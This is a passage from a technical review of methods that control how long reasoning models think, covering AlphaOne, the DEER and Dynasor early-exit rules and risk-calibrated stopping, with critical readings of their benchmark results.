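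An appendix on AIME 2024 names linear increase as the best schedule, almost certainly by mistake. The appendix then says the result supports slow thinking first, and the best gains in its chart, 6.7 and 3.3 points, match those for linear anneal in the main results.

To see how often "wait" should appear, the researchers tested constant probabilities from 0 to 1. Accuracy was poor at the extremes, including at 0.1, and decent over a wide range in between. Raising $\alpha$ lengthened the thinking phase, but accuracy peaked at a middle value.

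### The main results

The main comparison covers the two DeepSeek models and QwQ-32B. The paper's reference for QwQ-32B links to an earlier preview version, so it is unclear which version the researchers ran. The benchmarks include AIME 2024, AMC23, MATH-500, OlympiadBench, Minerva (272 undergraduate science problems) and LiveCodeBench (400 Python programming tasks). The researchers capped every output at 8,192 tokens.

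AlphaOne was compared with two other methods. One was the "Wait" procedure from s1, applied without s1's training and with about two insertions near the end of the trace. The other was Chain of Draft, a 2025 method that prompts the model to use at most five words per reasoning step.

The benchmark columns in this table give accuracy in percent. The last two columns give the average gain in points over the unmodified model and the average number of output tokens.

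| Model and method | AIME | AMC23 | Minerva | MATH-500 | LiveCode | Olympiad | Gain | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, unmodified | 23.3 | 57.5 | 32.0 | 79.2 | 17.8 | 38.8 | – | 5,719 |
| 1.5B, s1 | 26.7 | 57.5 | 31.6 | 78.2 | 17.0 | 38.5 | 0.15 | 6,412 |
| 1.5B, Chain of Draft | 30.0 | 65.0 | 29.0 | 81.4 | 20.3 | 40.6 | 2.95 | 5,310 |
| 1.5B, AlphaOne | 30.0 | 70.0 | 34.2 | 81.0 | 24.8 | 45.5 | 6.15 | 4,946 |
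| 7B, unmodified | 46.7 | 82.5 | 40.4 | 87.6 | 43.5 | 50.4 | – | 4,995 |
| 7B, s1 | 46.7 | 80.0 | 42.3 | 92.8 | 44.0 | 54.2 | 1.48 | 6,219 |
| 7B, Chain of Draft | 43.3 | 87.5 | 43.4 | 88.8 | 45.0 | 53.5 | 1.73 | 4,004 |
| 7B, AlphaOne | 50.0 | 90.0 | 42.3 | 91.2 | 49.8 | 55.7 | 4.65 | 4,939 |
| QwQ-32B, unmodified | 40.0 | 77.5 | 47.8 | 90.2 | 67.0 | 53.6 | – | 3,239 |
| QwQ-32B, s1 | 43.3 | 77.5 | 46.7 | 90.8 | 66.5 | 55.1 | 0.63 | 3,442 |
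| QwQ-32B, Chain of Draft | 46.7 | 80.0 | 47.4 | 90.6 | 66.8 | 57.2 | 2.10 | 2,845 |
| QwQ-32B, AlphaOne | 53.3 | 87.5 | 46.0 | 89.4 | 75.8 | 56.1 | 5.33 | 2,811 |

AlphaOne has the best score alone in 11 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, ties for best in one, and comes behind at least one rival in six. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' claim that it is consistently more accurate than every baseline on every model and benchmark. With QwQ-32B, it scored below the unmodified model on Minerva and MATH-500, where it came last of the four methods.

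The average gains also give small benchmarks a lot of weight. One problem is worth 3.3 points on AIME and 2.5 on AMC23, so QwQ-32B's gains of 13.3 and 10 points there amount to four problems each, yet they supply most of its average gain. Across all 1,917 problems, AlphaOne solved about 95 more with the smallest model (5.0 points), 88 more with the 7-billion-parameter model (4.6 points) and 51 more with QwQ-32B (2.7 points). Counting every problem equally therefore hardly changes the gains for the two smaller models but halves QwQ-32B's, and 35 of its 51 extra problems come from LiveCodeBench.

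The best evidence for AlphaOne in the table comes from LiveCodeBench. With AlphaOne, the three models solved 28, 25 and 35 more of its 400 tasks than they did unmodified, while neither competing method added more than ten. The two smaller models' gains on OlympiadBench, about 45 and 36 problems out of 675, are also hard to attribute to chance.

AlphaOne's token savings are uneven. It shortened the smallest model's output by 14% and QwQ-32B's by 13%, but the 7-billion-parameter model's by only 1%. Chain of Draft saved much more with that model and needs no access to the sampler. On LiveCodeBench, QwQ-32B's best large benchmark, AlphaOne lengthened the output from 5,092 tokens to 5,824.

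To combine accuracy and length in one number, the paper introduces a score called REP, which divides the gain in accuracy by the length of the thinking phase as a share of the cap:

$$\text{REP} = \frac{A_{\text{method}} - A_{\text{base}}}{\text{thinking tokens} / 8192}$$

AlphaOne beats the other methods on most benchmarks by this measure, but the measure is badly designed. A method that keeps accuracy the same and halves the number of tokens scores zero. When a method loses accuracy, using more tokens improves its score. A 2-point loss scores about −8 with 2,000 thinking tokens and about −2 with 8,000. The accuracy and token columns are more informative.

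### Repeat runs and other models

The scores in the main table are consistent with single runs, since each AIME score is a whole number of problems out of 30. For the published version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues ran the smallest model 32 times on every problem. AlphaOne's gains were 9.2 points on AIME, 12.2 on AMC23, 1.7 on Minerva, 3.7 on MATH-500, 5.8 on LiveCodeBench and 6.7 on OlympiadBench. The average gain was 6.55 points, slightly more than in the single run.

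The repeat runs largely rule out chance as the explanation for the smallest model's gain, but they don't address the other two models' results. They also left out s1 and Chain of Draft, so the ranking of the methods still rests on single runs.

The published version adds two models. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, AlphaOne raised scores from 26.7% to 33.3% on AIME, from 70% to 80% on AMC23 and from 45.6% to 52.9% on OlympiadBench. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning gained one problem each on AIME and AMC23 and 2.4 points on OlympiadBench, though the paper claims large gains for it too.

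AlphaOne still improved scores when the prompt changed. One variant added irrelevant sentences about the benchmarks, and another added instructions to explore each question thoroughly. Without AlphaOne, the smallest model's score on AMC23 varied between 55% and 62.5% across prompts, and AlphaOne added at least 10 points each time. AlphaOne also improved the same model's scores on mathematics problems in Chinese, French, German, Russian and Japanese, by 1.6 points in French and Japanese and by 8 in Russian.

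### Getting the model to stop

After a stretch with many inserted "wait"s, the model goes on rechecking and becomes less likely to produce the end-of-thinking token. Zhang and colleagues call this "slow thinking inertia". To measure its cost, they removed the last step, the replacement of "wait" after the switch point. Each cell gives accuracy and the average number of tokens:

| Model and benchmark | Unmodified | AlphaOne without the last step | Full AlphaOne |
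|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, AIME | 23.3% (7,280) | 26.7% (7,929) | 30.0% (5,916) |
| 1.5B, AMC23 | 57.5% (5,339) | 47.5% (6,903) | 70.0% (4,952) |
| 7B, AIME | 46.7% (6,648) | 30.0% (7,666) | 50.0% (6,827) |
| 7B, AMC23 | 82.5% (4,624) | 75.0% (5,878) | 90.0% (4,397) |

In three of the four cases, adding the "wait"s without the last step made the model do worse than using no controller. On AMC23, the smallest model solved four fewer problems this way than with no controller, and nine fewer than with full AlphaOne.

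The unmodified score for the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME comes from the paper's main results. The paper's version of this comparison instead gives 38.8% and 5,999 tokens, which are exactly the smallest model's figures on OlympiadBench. A single run on 30 problems also can't produce a score of 38.8%, so this must be a copying error. It understates the harm, showing a drop of 8.8 points instead of 16.7.

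One end-of-thinking token is rarely enough to get the model out of this state. The researchers counted how many problems the smallest model was still reasoning about after each forced token:

| Forced end-of-thinking tokens | AIME | AMC23 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% | 75.0% | 45.0% | 92.8% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 67.5% | 39.4% | 87.8% |
| 3 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 12.8% | 4.3% |
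| 4 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On 29 of 30 AIME problems, the model wrote more "Wait"s and kept working on the solution after the first end-of-thinking token. It took four of these tokens to get the model to answer most of the problems. AlphaOne handles this by replacing every later "wait" with the end-of-thinking token until the model stops rechecking. Larger models such as QwQ-32B behaved similarly.

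These figures also cast doubt on budget forcing, which relies on the model to stop at the first end-of-thinking token. But the models in these tests had already had many "wait"s inserted into their reasoning, and a model without them may stop more readily.

### The cap and the missing comparison

The 8,192-token cap complicates all these results, although the switch point never reached it. The highest switch point was 6,881 tokens, for QwQ-32B on LiveCodeBench, and the researchers raised $\alpha$ only as far as the cap allowed.

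The unmodified models did hit the token cap. The smallest model averaged 7,280 tokens on AIME, so the cap must have cut off many of its traces before they produced an answer. AlphaOne pushes the model to finish while it still has enough tokens left to answer, so some of its gain may come from finishing in time. A simple maximum gave s1-32B the same benefit when it was stuck in a loop.

The pattern of gains fits this explanation. In the 32-run test, the unmodified model wrote the most on AIME, LiveCodeBench, OlympiadBench and AMC23, where AlphaOne gained between 5.8 and 12.2 points. On Minerva and MATH-500, where outputs were shorter, it gained 1.7 and 3.7. QwQ-32B likewise lost accuracy on the two benchmarks where its normal output was shortest. Longer outputs also tend to come from harder problems, so the pattern is only suggestive.

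The cap also affects the ablation. Without the last step, the smallest model averaged 7,929 tokens on AIME, so nearly all its traces ended at or near the cap. With a cap four times as high, some might have reached the correct answer.

The tight token budget also puts s1 at a disadvantage, because s1 works by lengthening a trace that already fills most of the budget. With s1's "Wait", the smallest model averaged 7,798 tokens on AIME, whereas some of the original s1 tests allowed about 30,000. The comparison shows that AlphaOne makes better use of a tight budget than two late "Wait"s do, but not which method would do better with a larger one.

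The multiplier is also misleading. An $\alpha$ of 1.4 seems to mean 40% more thinking, but for the smallest model the switch point came before the average length of the unmodified output on all six benchmarks. The gap was widest on LiveCodeBench, where the software began closing traces at 3,041 tokens, less than half the average output of 6,990 tokens on the full benchmark. That switch point was 1.4 times the average thinking phase on ten sampled questions, which was 2,172 tokens. Either the ten questions were unrepresentative or the model's answers after thinking were extremely long.

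Running the same models with the same switch point but no inserted "wait"s would separate the two explanations, but the main comparison doesn't include such a run. The closest evidence is the poor accuracy at a constant probability of 0.1. If the last step was active in those tests, stopping in time can't explain the whole gain.

The choice of word provides further evidence. On AMC23, Zhang and colleagues replaced "Wait" with seven other words for the smallest model, which scores 57.5% unmodified. "Hmm" scored 72.5%, "Wait" and "Alternatively" 70%, "Then" 65%, "Maybe" 62.5%, "But" 60%, and "However" and "Though" 55%. "Wait" beat "However" by six problems, which suggests that finishing in time isn't all that matters, since the word should then make little difference. But "Then" doesn't normally start a check and still gained three problems over the unmodified model, which suggests that some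 of the benefit comes from the rest of the procedure. Both mechanisms probably contribute, in unknown proportions.

The ranking of the words is unreliable. In the first version of the paper, "Wait" scored 30% on the same AIME test, "Hmm" 20% and "Alternatively" 16.7%, the last two below the unmodified model's 23.3%. The researchers then suggested that the other words gave the model weaker cues. On AMC23, "Hmm" scored higher than "Wait".

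### Using it outside a benchmark

AlphaOne needs an estimate of how long the model usually thinks about the kind of question it will receive. On a benchmark, this estimate is the average over ten sample questions. For QwQ-32B, the averages range from 1,493 tokens on MATH-500 to 4,915 on LiveCodeBench. Neither the unmodified model nor the two rival methods use this information. A chat service receives a mix of algebra and programming questions, so a single average would put the switch point too late for algebra and too early for programming. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that $\alpha$ may be poorly set without sample questions, though they argue that a fairly broad range of values works. They suggest training a separate network to choose the switch point for each problem.

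*CyclicReflex* (2025), published a month after AlphaOne, proposes a different schedule. It compares words such as "wait" to the learning rate, which sets how large a step a model takes at each update in training. The reasoning stagnates if the model uses too few of these words and loops without reaching a solution if it uses too many. The paper therefore varies them in cycles, as is sometimes done with the learning rate. If cycles work as well as a steady decline, AlphaOne's finding that slow thinking should come first would describe one of several workable schedules, not a general rule about how models should reason.

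Zhang and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier, and warn that future models may change course without writing "wait". The controller could then no longer slow the model down. It also couldn't stop the model, because its last step does nothing until a "wait" appears. There seems to be no published replication of AlphaOne on a model from 2026.

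## Deciding when to stop: early-exit rules

Budget forcing and AlphaOne set their limits before the model starts on a question, so easy and hard questions get the same plan. An early-exit rule checks the trace as it grows and ends it when further reasoning seems unlikely to improve the answer.

Most of these rules rely on trial answers. The software copies the unfinished trace, appends a phrase that forces an answer, and records what the model writes. It then deletes the copy, and the original trace continues unchanged. Models can often give the right answer well before they stop reasoning, so stopping early could avoid much of the reasoning. But it is hard to detect that point without the right answer to check against. A controller called DEER stops the reasoning when the model is confident enough in a trial answer, and another called Dynasor stops it when successive trial answers agree.

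### DEER: stop when the model is confident

Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, treat "wait" as a chance to stop, whereas s1 adds the word to keep the model going. DEER repeats these steps:

1. The software watches the trace for "wait".
2. When the word appears, the software replaces it with a request for the final answer, and the model writes a trial answer.
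3. The software computes a confidence score from the probabilities of the answer's tokens.
4. If the score exceeds a threshold, normally 0.95, the software closes the thinking phase and the model answers from the reasoning it has. Otherwise the software deletes the trial answer and the model continues from the original "wait".

If the trial answer has $n$ tokens and $p_i$ is the probability of the most likely token at position $i$, the confidence is

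$$C = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n)^{1/n}.$$

Taking the root keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they have more tokens. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* that closing the thinking phase, as in step 4, doesn't always end the reasoning.

Yang and colleagues tested DEER on 11 models. Across five benchmarks, it shortened the output by 38% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, 43% for Qwen3-14B and 19% for QwQ-32B. Average accuracy rose by about 5, 1 and 1.4 points, respectively.

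The 5-point gain is doubtful because the unmodified 7-billion-parameter model scored only 23.7% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. In *The Zero-Step Thinking*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) got 47.5% from the same model with no controller, far above the 31.3% it scored with DEER. The cap on output length may have cut off many of the unmodified model's traces. Yang and colleagues report that DEER gains more accuracy when the cap is tight, so part of its benefit, like AlphaOne's, probably comes from finishing within the cap.

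Confidence is also a poor guide if the model is overconfident. According to *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), Qwen3 models are overconfident, so DEER's original setup also requires the model to produce the end-of-thinking token on its own after the trial answer. On MATH-500, a version that used only this requirement was more accurate than one that used only the confidence score.

### Dynasor: stop when the answers agree

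Dynasor, which Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*, ignores the model's confidence and doesn't wait for a transition token. Its loop runs as follows:

1. At a fixed interval, for example every 64 tokens, the software appends "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the opening of a final answer.
2. The software records the trial answer and deletes the added text. If the answer contains a word such as "wait" or "hmm", the software doesn't count it.
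3. The software computes the share of the last $w$ trial answers that match the newest one.
4. If the share reaches a threshold $\tau$, the software ends the trace. Otherwise the model continues to the next check.

With $y_j$ as the trial answer at check $j$, the share at check $k$ is

$$C_k = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=k-w+1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[y_j = y_k],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The default setting in the released code stops after three identical answers in a row.

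Fu and colleagues report that Dynasor used 11–29% fewer tokens at the same accuracy. They tested it on MATH-500, AMC23 and AIME 2024, using models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

They also offer a proof that stopping this way preserves accuracy, assuming that the model's output probabilities eventually settle and stay settled. The proof requires a run of matching answers long enough to detect this. Three matches aren't enough if a model can repeat a wrong answer for a while and then correct it. Even when the assumption holds, the proof only shows that the early answer matches the one the full trace would have given, and that answer may be wrong.

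### One trace under both rules

In an invented example, a model has to work out the total saving on a $150 jacket when a shop takes 20% off and then another 10% off the reduced price. The price falls to $120 and then to $108, so the answer is $42. Adding the two percentages to get 30% gives the wrong answer, $45.

| Token | State of the trace | Trial answer | DEER | Dynasor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
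| 64 | Restates the question | 45 | – | Continue |
| 128 | Lists the discounts | 45 | – | Two matches, continue |
| 150 | Writes "wait" | 45 | Confidence 0.72, continue | – |
| 192 | Works out the first discount | 45 | – | Three matches, exit |
| 310 | Has reached 42, writes "wait" | 42 | Confidence 0.98, exit | – |

Without a controller, the trace would run to 640 tokens and end with 42. DEER saves about half of those tokens and gets the right answer. Dynasor saves 70% but gets a wrong answer, because the model keeps giving the obvious guess until it has done the calculation.

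DEER gets it right only because the model was unsure at token 150. For example, if the model gave the digit "4" a probability of 0.96 and "5" a probability of 0.54, the confidence would be $\sqrt{0.96 \times 0.54} = 0.72$. If the probability of "5" had been 0.95, the confidence would have been 0.955, and DEER would have stopped with 45 even earlier than Dynasor. Both candidate answers start with 4, so the first digit raises the confidence without helping to tell them apart.

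### How often agreement comes too soon

Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, measured how often agreement between trial answers is misleading. They generated complete traces with Qwen3-8B and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on MATH-500, AMC23 and AIME 2024, using three random seeds. They then took trial answers at many points in the finished traces, so no stopping rule could alter the reasoning it was tested on.

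In one set of 684 traces, 679 had three matching trial answers in a row at some point. Half of these first agreements came within the first tenth of the trace, and those answers were right only 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% when the model ran to completion. When the first agreement came 40% to 60% of the way through, the answer was right 77% of the time.

Leaving out hesitant answers, as Dynasor does, didn't solve the problem. With that filter, the DeepSeek model's answer at the first agreement was right in 50.5% of cases on MATH-500, compared with 90.7% for its complete traces. In almost half of its 1,500 traces, the model reached agreement on an answer and later dropped it, and 84% of those traces ended with the correct answer.

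Some of the agreed answers were hardly real answers. On a problem where the correct answer is a cosine of −24/25, the model gave 0 for the first 27 trial answers, up to token 1,728 of 3,683, and later reached the correct value. On a problem about what fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches, every trial answer from token 384 to token 1,600 was the letter D, although the question has no lettered options.

Requiring more matches reduces these errors, but the savings shrink too. In this comparison, the software asked for a trial answer every 128 tokens and couldn't stop before token 512:

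| Matching answers required | Stops on an answer the model later drops | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 92% |
| 3 | 34% | 76% |
| 12 | 11% | 32% |
| 24 | 7% | 13% |
| 30 | 7% | 8% |

With 12 matches, 216 of the 2,045 stops came on an answer that the model would have dropped. In 155 of them, stopping prevented a correction. In 45, it replaced one wrong answer with another, and in 16 it saved a right answer that the model would have abandoned. Most of these traces ended correctly when left alone, so the prevented corrections were bound to outnumber the saved answers. Still, 155 lost answers is a large loss for saving a third of the tokens.

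### Could a better agreement rule work?

Mo and colleagues tried 3,520 agreement rules, varying the number of answers compared, the share that had to match, the interval and the minimum trace length. To pass their strictest test, a rule had to lose at most 1 point of accuracy, save at least 10% of tokens, and save some tokens in at least 80% of the 18 combinations of model, benchmark and seed. Two looser tests allowed losses of 2 and 3.5 points but required savings of 20% and 30%, respectively.

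No agreement rule passed any of the tests. DEER passed all three. At the most cautious setting that passed, it lost 0.33 points and saved 28.2%. It also passed on two models that the researchers hadn't used to choose the settings.

The complete failure of the agreement rules depends partly on how the researchers averaged the results. Each combination counted equally, although the AIME sets had six problems and the MATH-500 sets had 100. When every problem counted equally, the best agreement rule that lost no more than 1 point saved 9.1%, just short of the requirement. Agreement still did much worse than DEER, but it may have some use on easier problems.

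In these tests, DEER's accuracy fell by 2.75 points with a threshold of 0.97, 5.9 points with 0.95 and 11.4 points with 0.90. Yang and colleagues had reported stable results from 0.90 to 0.97, but Mo and colleagues used a different version of DEER, which submitted the trial answer instead of letting the model write a conclusion. The threshold therefore needs testing on each model before the default can be trusted.

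Mo and colleagues changed one feature at a time to see why DEER did better. Within the 1-point limit, agreement rules saved at most 0.2% when they took trial answers at fixed intervals, and 3.9% when they took them at natural breaks in the reasoning, as DEER does. Confidence rules saved 13.9% and 28.3%, respectively. Switching from agreement to confidence helped more than moving the trial answers to natural breaks.

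The evidence on Dynasor is contradictory. When Mo and colleagues ran its released default, accuracy fell by 56–70 points and token use by 77–90%. Yang and colleagues tested a version that also required three matching answers. It stopped late and saved only 7–16% of tokens, but average accuracy stayed about the same or rose. Mo and colleagues suggest that the original results came from an easier benchmark, but Fu and colleagues report savings on the same three benchmarks. The interval between trial answers or the strictness of the stopping rule may explain the difference. The accuracy losses are good evidence against the released default, but not against every version of Dynasor.

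### Reading a forced answer as a belief

A forced answer can depend on the phrase used to force it, so it may not show what the model currently believes. Mo and colleagues forced answers from the same unfinished traces with two different phrases. The answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third.

If the model had already settled on a wrong answer, both phrases should have produced it, but early in a trace the answer often depends on which phrase is used. Fu and colleagues state that the exact wording isn't critical, which is true of average accuracy. Across 46,360 comparisons, the two phrases' rates of correct answers differed by only 0.9 points. However, the wording can still change the model's answer to an individual question.

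The model may still lean toward one answer. But if it is almost evenly split between 45 and 42, a small change in the prompt's wording could change which one it gives. In that case, a forced answer is better understood as a guess made under a particular prompt than as a conclusion.

Asking for a trial answer repeatedly adds less evidence than it seems to, because successive answers come from the same trace and share most of their text, including its mistakes. With voting over separate traces, which Ghosal and colleagues found useful, answers from different lines of reasoning can outvote a wrong one.

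Mo and colleagues also had two people label 134 cases in which the trial answers agreed but were wrong. The model had settled on the wrong answer in about a quarter of them. In 57% it hadn't settled on any answer, and in the rest the answer was an artefact of the format, like the letter D. These cases came from one model and a short agreement window, which makes unsettled answers more common, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

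One forced answer early in the trace is therefore weak evidence for an overseer who wants to know when a model reached its answer. Forcing the answer again with a differently worded prompt is a check that takes little compute. Mo and colleagues suggest stopping only when the answers from two wordings agree, but they haven't tested this as a stopping rule.

### A stopping rule with a bound on risk

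None of these rules limits how many right answers the user will lose. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, set such a limit by calibrating rules on questions with known answers. One of their rules, HiddenStop, uses a probe that reads the model's hidden state, meaning the activations at the latest token:

1. At each of 14 fixed points, from 0 to 12,288 tokens, the probe takes the hidden state from one layer and estimates the probability that stopping is safe.
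2. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the software ends the trace and forces an answer.
3. Otherwise, the model continues to the next point.

Stopping early counts as safe if the forced answer is right, or if the full trace would also have ended with a wrong answer. The risk $R$ of a threshold is the probability that full reasoning gives the right answer and early exit gives a wrong one. The operator chooses a maximum risk $\alpha$ and an error level $\delta$, both 5% in the main experiments.

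The calibration method is called Learn-then-Test. Before looking at the calibration results, the operator lists the candidate thresholds from the most cautious to the most aggressive. For each threshold in turn, the operator counts the right answers lost, $k$, on $n$ calibration questions. The threshold passes if

$$P(\text{Bin}(n, \alpha) \le k) \le \delta,$$

which means that so few losses would be unlikely if the true risk were $\alpha$ or more. Testing stops at the first failure, and the operator uses the cheapest threshold that passed. If none saves tokens, the model reasons to the end.

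With 100 calibration questions, a threshold that loses one right answer passes because the probability is 3.7%, but one that loses two fails because the probability is 11.8%. A threshold that loses none needs at least 59 questions to pass.

The guarantee is

$$P(R \le \alpha \text{ for every threshold that passes}) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The probability is over the choice of calibration questions and the randomness in generating their traces and forced answers. The guarantee assumes that calibration and later questions are drawn independently from the same distribution, and that the randomness in generation is independent across questions.

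The bound applies to the share of all questions, not to any particular answer. If a model gets 60% of questions right with full reasoning, a 5% risk could mean losing one in twelve of those right answers.

The guarantee holds even when the probe is poor, but the rule then saves less. With Qwen3-8B, HiddenStop's probe had an AUROC of only 0.69 on MATH-500 and 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. The measured risks were 2.2% and 3.3%, well within the limit, and the savings were 14.1% and 18.9%.

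The assumption about the questions matters much more. Dong and colleagues calibrated two other rules on one benchmark and used them on another. Each rule exceeded the 5% risk limit in 18 of 44 pairs of benchmarks. When they moved from grade-school problems to MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, both rules lost more than a fifth of all questions. Recalibrating on the new benchmark brought the average risk back under 5% in every pair. In ordinary use, an operator wouldn't notice this problem, because they never see the answer that full reasoning would have given. To check for it, the operator has to let some labelled questions run to the end.

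### When a learned rule beats a fixed limit

An early-exit rule looks better than it should when it is compared only with full reasoning, because capping every question at the same length also saves tokens. Dong and colleagues therefore compared LearnStop, a classifier trained on labelled questions, with a fixed limit calibrated to the same 5% risk. LearnStop bases its decision to stop on the length of the trace so far, the confidence and stability of the trial answers, and the frequency of words such as "wait".

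They tested 15 combinations of four models and five benchmarks. The average savings were close, at 22.7% for LearnStop and 20.5% for the fixed limit, but the results varied widely:

| Benchmark and model | Fixed limit | LearnStop |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 50.6% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 13.7% | 25.2% |
| GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-32B | 4.7% | 19.2% |
| MATH-500, 7B DeepSeek model | 22.9% | 18.8% |
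| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 19.2% |

LearnStop did best on GSM8K and MATH-500 with the two Qwen3 models, where it saved 10–17 points more than the fixed limit. On GPQA Diamond, the models reach some right answers very late, so a safe fixed limit has to be long for every question, while LearnStop can stop early on the other questions. On MMLU-Pro, the fixed limit saved more on average with all four models. The models get 18–41% of MMLU-Pro questions wrong even with full reasoning, and cutting those traces short doesn't lower accuracy.

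Rules based on a single signal usually did worse than the fixed limit. Agreement alone saved less than the limit in 14 of the 15 combinations. A policy that calibrated confidence, entropy, agreement and sudden jumps in confidence together saved less in 13. These results weaken the case for DEER, since the tests by Mo and colleagues didn't include a fixed limit, but they don't settle it, because Dong and colleagues measured confidence at fixed points instead of at each "wait".

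The better method also depends on how much risk the operator accepts. In eight of the 15 combinations, it changed at least once as the maximum risk rose from 5% to 20%. Dong and colleagues recommend calibrating both methods on the operator's own questions and using whichever needs less compute. All the models in these comparisons date from 2025, so an operator with a newer model would need to repeat the comparison.

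The cost of trial answers can also affect which rule saves the most. LearnStop prompts the model for up to 14 of them, which adds little cost if the system keeps the earlier text in memory. If it must pay to reprocess that text each time, LearnStop's advantage on GSM8K and MATH-500 with Qwen3 disappears once an input token costs 3–8% as much as an output token. HiddenStop prompts for an answer only when it stops. With input tokens at a quarter of the output price, it saved 9.5% on MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, compared with 7.1% for the fixed limit and nothing for LearnStop.

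## Whether the model obeys the inserted tokens

Every controller described so far works only if the model responds to the inserted tokens as intended. With AlphaOne, models often kept reasoning after the software closed the thinking phase, but their traces were full of inserted "wait"s. Koh and colleagues tested the end-of-thinking token on traces the models had written themselves.

### Reasoning that continues in the answer

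Koh and colleagues let DEER or Dynasor choose a stopping point, inserted the end-of-thinking token there, and had the model write its answer. They used four models from 2025 and 2,087 questions from GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond. Partway through some answers, the model wrote another end-of-thinking token, as if it were still in the thinking phase. The regeneration rate is the share of questions on which this happened.

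The figures below are averages over the five benchmarks. The last two columns compare each controller with the same model reasoning to the end.

| Model and controller | Regeneration rate | Thinking tokens saved | All tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B DeepSeek model, DEER | 2.2% | 26% | 19% |
| 1.5B DeepSeek model, Dynasor | 2.5% | 48% | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B, DEER | 1.3% | 32% | 26% |
| Qwen3-14B, Dynasor | 2.8% | 64% | 40% |
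| 14B DeepSeek model, DEER | 16.3% | 22% | 4% |
| 14B DeepSeek model, Dynasor | 28.4% | 45% | 14% |
| QwQ-32B, DEER | 33.9% | 44% | 9% |
| QwQ-32B, Dynasor | 22.8% | 57% | 25% |

Model size alone doesn't explain the differences, because the two 14-billion-parameter models have very different averages. The averages give the small AIME and AMC sets as much weight as the larger sets. If every question is weighted equally, the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model regenerated the token on 8.5% of questions with DEER (178 of 2,087).

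Longer answers cancel much of the saving in thinking tokens. With DEER, QwQ-32B's average answer grew from 636 tokens to 2,282. This comparison may overstate the effect, since the controlled runs had a looser limit on answer length than the uncontrolled ones. Still, counting only thinking tokens makes the controller's total saving look far larger than it is.

Models regenerated the end-of-thinking token only when software had inserted it, never after ending their thinking naturally. They did so more often when the early exit removed more of the reasoning. For the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on MATH-500 with DEER, the rate was low when the exit removed less than a fifth of the trace and about 40% when it removed more than nine tenths.

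The software also inserted the token when a trace reached its maximum length, as budget forcing does. The same model regenerated the token in 5 of 23 such cases on MATH-500 and 4 of 13 on AIME. The numbers are small, but they make the 100% control score that Muennighoff and colleagues gave budget forcing less convincing, because that score ignores any reasoning after the inserted token.

The inserted "wait"s probably explain why the model was much harder to stop under AlphaOne. The 1.5-billion-parameter model kept reasoning on 29 of 30 AIME problems under AlphaOne, but in the tests by Koh and colleagues it regenerated the token on only two. But the two measures differ, and the regeneration rate misses answers in which the model keeps reasoning without writing the token again.

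The text before the regenerated token looks like ordinary reasoning. When the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model regenerated the token on AIME with DEER, the median answer had 4,674 tokens and 22 uses of "wait" before the last regenerated token, and 463 tokens and no uses of "wait" after it. Models also tend to write a boxed final answer just before they stop thinking on their own. Boxed answers were rare before the inserted token but common before the regenerated one.

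Koh and colleagues use the term "spurious CoT termination" for cases where the software has closed the thinking phase but the model continues reasoning in the answering phase. In 168 such cases from the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the length of the continued reasoning correlated at 0.67 with the number of thinking tokens that the early exit had saved. The length of the text after the regenerated token correlated at 0.71 with the length of the model's normal answer. It seems the model often does the missing reasoning first and then answers as usual.

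A correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. The 168 cases also come from benchmarks that differ widely in difficulty. Harder problems need more reasoning, so an early exit saves more tokens on them and leaves more work undone. This could produce part of the correlation even if the two lengths were only loosely related within each benchmark.

### Drawing more attention to the token

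Koh and colleagues suspected that the model pays too little attention to the inserted token while writing its answer. To test this, they used exit-token attention biasing, which raises the attention score of that one token. If the token is at position $I$, and $s_{i,I}$ is the score that a later position $i$ gives it, the new score is

$$\tilde{s}_{i,I} = s_{i,I} + \alpha \quad \text{for every } i > I.$$

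The software adds the same $\alpha$ throughout the network. The model then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, so a token that had weight $a$ now has weight

$$\frac{a e^{\alpha}}{1 - a + a e^{\alpha}}.$$

With $\alpha = 4$, a weight of 1% becomes about 36%.

For the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with DEER, this setting lowered the average regeneration rate from 16.3% to 3.8% and shortened the average answer from 1,252 tokens to 667. Accuracy rose from 73.3% to 75.1%. The effect depended on the choice of token. Drawing attention to the token that opens the thinking phase, or to one ten places before the exit, didn't clearly help, and drawing it to the token just before the exit made the results worse.

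The average hides a loss of accuracy on the traces that the method was meant to fix. This table separates them from the rest:

| Benchmark | Traces with regeneration | Accuracy before and after | Other traces | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 8 | 50.0% → 50.0% | 22 | 50.0% → 54.5% |
| AMC | 9 | 100.0% → 100.0% | 31 | 80.6% → 83.9% |
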